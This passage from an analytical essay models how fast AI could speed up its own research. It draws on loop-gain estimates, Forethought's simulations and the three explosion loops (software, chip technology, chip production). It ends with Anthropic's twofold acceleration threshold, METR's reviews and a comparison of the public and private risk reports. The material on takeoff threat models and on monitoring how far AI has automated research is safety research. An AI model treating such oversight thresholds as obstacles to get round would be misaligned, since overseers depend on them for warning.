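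Chinese developers have tried to compensate. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research after the 2022 controls put relatively more emphasis on methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of a model for a new task. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. The timing doesn't establish that the controls caused this work, since research on efficiency might have grown anyway. The evidence also covers only what developers worked on, and the test requires knowing how much progress that work brought.

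Copying is the main obstacle to measuring that. A follower needs fewer experiments than a leader because the leader has already found out which ideas work. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese developers make extensive use of American open models. Around major US policy events, developers also made more copies of language-model code to work on, with weekly copies per project rising by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. A small gap in ability between the two countries could therefore reflect good access to other people's discoveries. A better test would be to count the improvements that chip-poor laboratories found first and see whether their share declines as the gap in chips widens.

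The size of the shortage is uncertain too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that US restrictions may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their systems, particularly if they used smuggled chips. Its database covered only 10 to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance. If Chinese laboratories have more chips than outsiders think, outsiders will overestimate how well those laboratories compensate for the shortage.

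A historical approach avoids comparing countries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues the innovations in leading open models, estimates the compute used to develop them, and examines how many of them developers could have found under various compute caps. A long list of discoveries that needed little compute would suggest that researchers can compensate for a shortage of it. But the discoverers worked in a field where others were running large experiments, and some of the low-compute ideas may have depended on what everyone had learned from those experiments.

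### From small experiments to large ones

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run many more tests if small ones are reliable. Researchers could check their reliability by testing a set of proposed improvements at several sizes and comparing the rankings. Small tests mainly need to be accurate enough to identify the right ideas, even if their estimates of the gains are wrong.

Chan and colleagues cite an example from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory that ran only the small test would have badly underestimated the gain but still chosen the Transformer. An idea that helps only above a certain size would be a more serious problem, because a laboratory that relied on small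 tests would reject it.

The final check of whether an idea works at the frontier requires training a frontier-size model, which only a few companies can afford. Outsiders can test smaller models and look for a trend, but one that holds over a thousandfold range of sizes might not hold over the next thousandfold. If only near-frontier results count, steady returns would also require tests to keep getting smaller as the automated workforce grows.

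Small training experiments could also show how much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. A laboratory could train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, using the same compute each time.

### What companies would have to publish

Most of these tests need numbers that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

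- the compute used to train models since 2024, and how fast algorithms have become more efficient at several scales
- total research spending each year, with an index of how the prices of the inputs have changed
- how that spending divides between people, data, experiment compute and the running of AI researchers
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately
- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how AI performs on real training problems
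- the gains from spending more on AI, on people, or on teams of both.

The estimated return to research depends on the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, with each input weighted by its share of spending. They assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. If running AI researchers made up 5% of spending and grew 100-fold in six months, inputs would grow much faster and the return would be 0.73.

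In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no one systematically reports how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic publishes its own estimate of how much research Claude leads, but it covers one company and uses that company's own definition, so it cannot be used to compare companies across the industry.

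Companies have reasons to keep this information private. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors. They suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide that returns had started to fall, or that the loop had begun to sustain itself, at a single company.

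Even good data may not end the disagreement. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the July 2025 workshop, concluded that experts who start from different assumptions about how AI research works can read the same evidence differently. Someone who thinks a last human step is holding progress back will expect slow progress until the loop closes, so years of slow progress won't change their mind. Chan and colleagues add that automating such a step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing their measures of automation. A laboratory could look for this effect in advance by letting AI direct a random selection of small projects from start to finish and comparing them with projects in which people still make the final decisions.

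## What the answer means for takeoff speed

We can measure takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the pace before AI began to help, happen in one calendar year. For the ten-step project, suppose software improved threefold a year before AI helped, and the supply of chips stays fixed once the loop closes. For the last column of the table, suppose also that software normally supplies half of all AI progress, and that growth in training compute supplies the other half and continues at its usual rate. The overall pace then doubles when the pace of software progress triples.

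| Returns for people | Returns for chips | Software progress after closure | Later course | Overall pace doubles when AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady | Ten years' worth in under six months | Accelerates until software nears its limits | the ninth step |
| Steady | Steady | Ten years' worth in under six months | Accelerates until software nears its limits | the fifth step |
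| Falling | Falling | 2.7 years' worth in the first year | Returns to the old pace after about 2.4 years | the tenth step |
| Steady | Falling | 2.7 years' worth in the first year | Returns to the old pace after about 2.4 years | the seventh step |

The returns to compensating for a shortage of people determine how much warning comes before the loop closes, and the returns to compensating for a shortage of chips determine how much progress follows and how long the fast period lasts. In the two cases where returns for chips fall, the laboratory makes about 4.6 years' worth of software progress before it returns to its old pace, so later software arrives a little over two years earlier than it would have if the loop had stayed open.

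### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the most detailed estimate of these quantities for a laboratory with fixed chips. They start from the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that from then on nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or review its legal risks. Their growth equation is the same as in the loop-gain model at ρ = 0, except that software has a final limit. The loop gain falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at that limit.

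They drew four parameters at random from these ranges and simulated the result many times:

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Loop gain just after the speed-up | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Percentage gain in pace from 1% more parallel labour (λ × s) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

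The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on AI researchers' guesses. Five researchers estimated the total gain directly, and their answers imply software progress about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic calculation gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements.

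Their loop gain starts from 1.4, the Epoch AI figure for computer vision that Eth and Davidson also used, and they adjust it for similar reasons. They raise it to about 4 to account for gains in ability, then lower it to 1.7 for fixed chips and to 1.2 for the progress they expect before full automation. Because 1.2 is so close to 1, a moderate change in any of these judgements would reverse the conclusion.

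The distance to the limits is the most speculative parameter. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, which suggests that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They multiply this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because human learning is far from ideal. People, for example, spend little of their lives on focused study and can share what they know only through language.

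The simulations gave a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

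Two variants test the model's simplifications. In one, the laboratory uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raises the probability of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, presumably because the variant starts further from the limits and with a higher loop gain.

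Both variants still assume steady returns to compensating for scarce chips, which is the assumption that matters most here. The next table relaxes that assumption. It keeps the paper's median values for λ, β and the distance to the limits, and gives labour and compute equal weights. The initial speed-up comes from the economic calculation, so the column for ρ = 0 starts at 15 instead of 8.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
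|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 15 times | 7.5 times | 4.3 times |
| Loop gain just afterwards | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Years of overall AI progress in the first year | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Software pace at the end of that year, relative to before | 3.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

Moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = −0.2 halves the initial jump but removes about 70% of the first year's progress, because the loop gain is now well below 1 and the jump fades. Forethought considers that range of ρ plausible, so its uncertainty about chips leaves open both a dramatic year and a moderately fast one.

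The probability of extreme compression, such as ten years of overall progress in one year, is even more sensitive to ρ. That much compression requires software to average 20 times its old pace. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is 32 times, which leaves little room once ideas get harder to find. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 5.7 times, so even three years of progress in one year, which requires an average of six times, is impossible without more chips. Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If that holds for the experiments that matter, it would restore much of the lost speed.

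### When chips join the loop

All these figures hold the supply of chips fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for a decade. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops with different delays. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data, and the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Factories must then adopt the new technology and produce a large stock of chips with it, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, and a new factory takes years.

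A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the work in that order because software is entirely virtual and AI companies have their own data about how to develop it. Specialists outside those companies pass much of the knowledge of chip design to one another, and chip production also requires advanced robots.

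The slower loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when production is included too. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling only the thinking that goes into the research would produce fewer, but they still expect more than one. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts the loop at the threshold for acceleration, and any improvement in robot design pushes it above. Scarce raw materials would work against this, though so far innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

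A cap on software progress need not end the acceleration. If the cap comes from scarce experiment compute, doubling the number of chips doubles the maximum pace. If software has reached its final limit, more and better chips can still train larger models and run more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, chip technology by another six, and chip production on Earth by another five.

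In the growth model, even a weak response in the supply of chips can raise the loop gain above 1. In the ten-step laboratory with falling returns for chips, a 1% improvement in software just after closure raises research input by only 0.14%, which makes the loop gain 0.41. Suppose the same improvement also leads, after some delay, to q% more chips, which the laboratory divides between experiments and automated researchers in the usual proportions. Both inputs then grow by a further q%, and so does research input, whatever the value of ρ. With β = 1/3, the loop gain becomes 3 × (0.14 + q), which passes 1 when q is about 0.2. Each doubling of software would then have to increase computing power by about 15%. Even if s fell to zero, an increase of 26% would be enough.

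That extra computing power could come from better designs, new factories, or customer payments that let the laboratory buy more chips. In each case, the acceleration can proceed only as fast as the chips arrive. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that it would take roughly a year to produce as many new chips as already exist. Falling returns may therefore lead to a short burst of software progress, a lull, and then a slower acceleration that lasts much longer. Governments would have more opportunity to influence the slower acceleration than the initial burst, because it would depend on suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

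### Fast without sustaining itself, and the reverse

A loop gain below 1 doesn't guarantee that a takeoff will be safe or slow. Davidson and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any very rapid progress caused by AI's feedback, including a single large speed-up with no further acceleration. If overall progress became five times as fast and stayed at that speed for three years, the loop wouldn't be sustaining an acceleration, but those three years would still bring 15 years of progress at the old rate.

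Institutions already have trouble keeping up with AI's ordinary pace of progress. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 30 countries, needed an interim update in 2025. Since the first edition that January, the best score on a very hard expert exam had risen from about 5% to 25%, and reasoning models had gone from novel to routine. METR treats this period as the slower one before the recent acceleration. At five times that pace, an annual report would have to cover what used to be five years of change.

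Each faster generation would also leave less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that it matters most to go slowly during the period when the most extreme risks emerge. A capped speed-up would shorten that period more than any other if it came just as AI was overtaking human experts, which is when Davidson and Houlden expect it.

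But a loop above the threshold can be slow. At a constant gain of 1.1, with β = 1/3 and software that initially improves threefold a year, the pace of improvement takes nearly 14 years to double. Even at a gain of 1.5, it takes almost three years. A government that learned only that the gain had passed 1 would not know whether it had months or a decade to respond.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

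Anthropic ties some of its safeguards to the measured speed of its research. According to Rodriguez, the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

Speed has become a more important warning sign because Anthropic can no longer learn much from tests of individual tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous edition, from February, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately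 supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

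In its November review, METR judged that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed this threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, credited the investigation to her colleagues. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she interpreted the later evidence and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic hasn't conceded this. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

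More data may not settle the dispute. The dividing line falls in the middle of the range that METR considers plausible for October, 1.3 to 3. The answer also depends on whether we count all the acceleration or only what AI causes. Based on METR's rough guess about AI's share, the figure for AI alone is nearer 1.7.

How useful the alarm is depends on the returns to compensation. Suppose AI takes over one of the ten steps every six months. If returns are steady for both people and chips, the alarm comes at the fifth step, when the overall pace doubles. That is a year before the loop gain passes 1 and two and a half years before the loop closes, which may be enough time to secure the models and set up monitoring. If returns are steady for people but fall for chips, the alarm comes 18 months before the loop closes. Software alone never sustains an acceleration in this case, but the safeguards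 would still be useful because software progresses at 3.9 times its old pace once the loop closes.

When returns for people fall, the alarm comes late. If returns for chips fall as well, the overall pace doubles only at closure, so the company gets no notice of the jump, which is modest and soon fades. The worst case is when returns for people fall but returns for chips hold steady, because the alarm then comes only six months before software progress more than triples and begins to accelerate itself. Even six months is optimistic. At the ninth step the overall pace has only just doubled, and with measurements as uncertain as METR's, the company could easily estimate that it had risen only 1.6 times. An analyst who estimated the loop gain would find 0.12 and might conclude that a self-sustaining loop was a long way off.

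Once the loop has closed, waiting for better measurements would not help. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment, and it measured the slope using a year's worth of models. If returns for chips are steady, the ten-step laboratory makes nearly three years' worth of software progress in its first eleven weeks.

To give earlier warning in the most abrupt case, an alarm would have to measure how well AI does the steps that people still do, such as choosing experiments, because the company's overall speed is a poor measure of that. Lowering the speed threshold to 1.5 would also help somewhat. The overall pace in that case reaches 1.6 with the eighth step, so the alarm would give a year's notice instead of six months. An alarm set at 1.5 would already have gone off, since Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026,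 according to thezvi.
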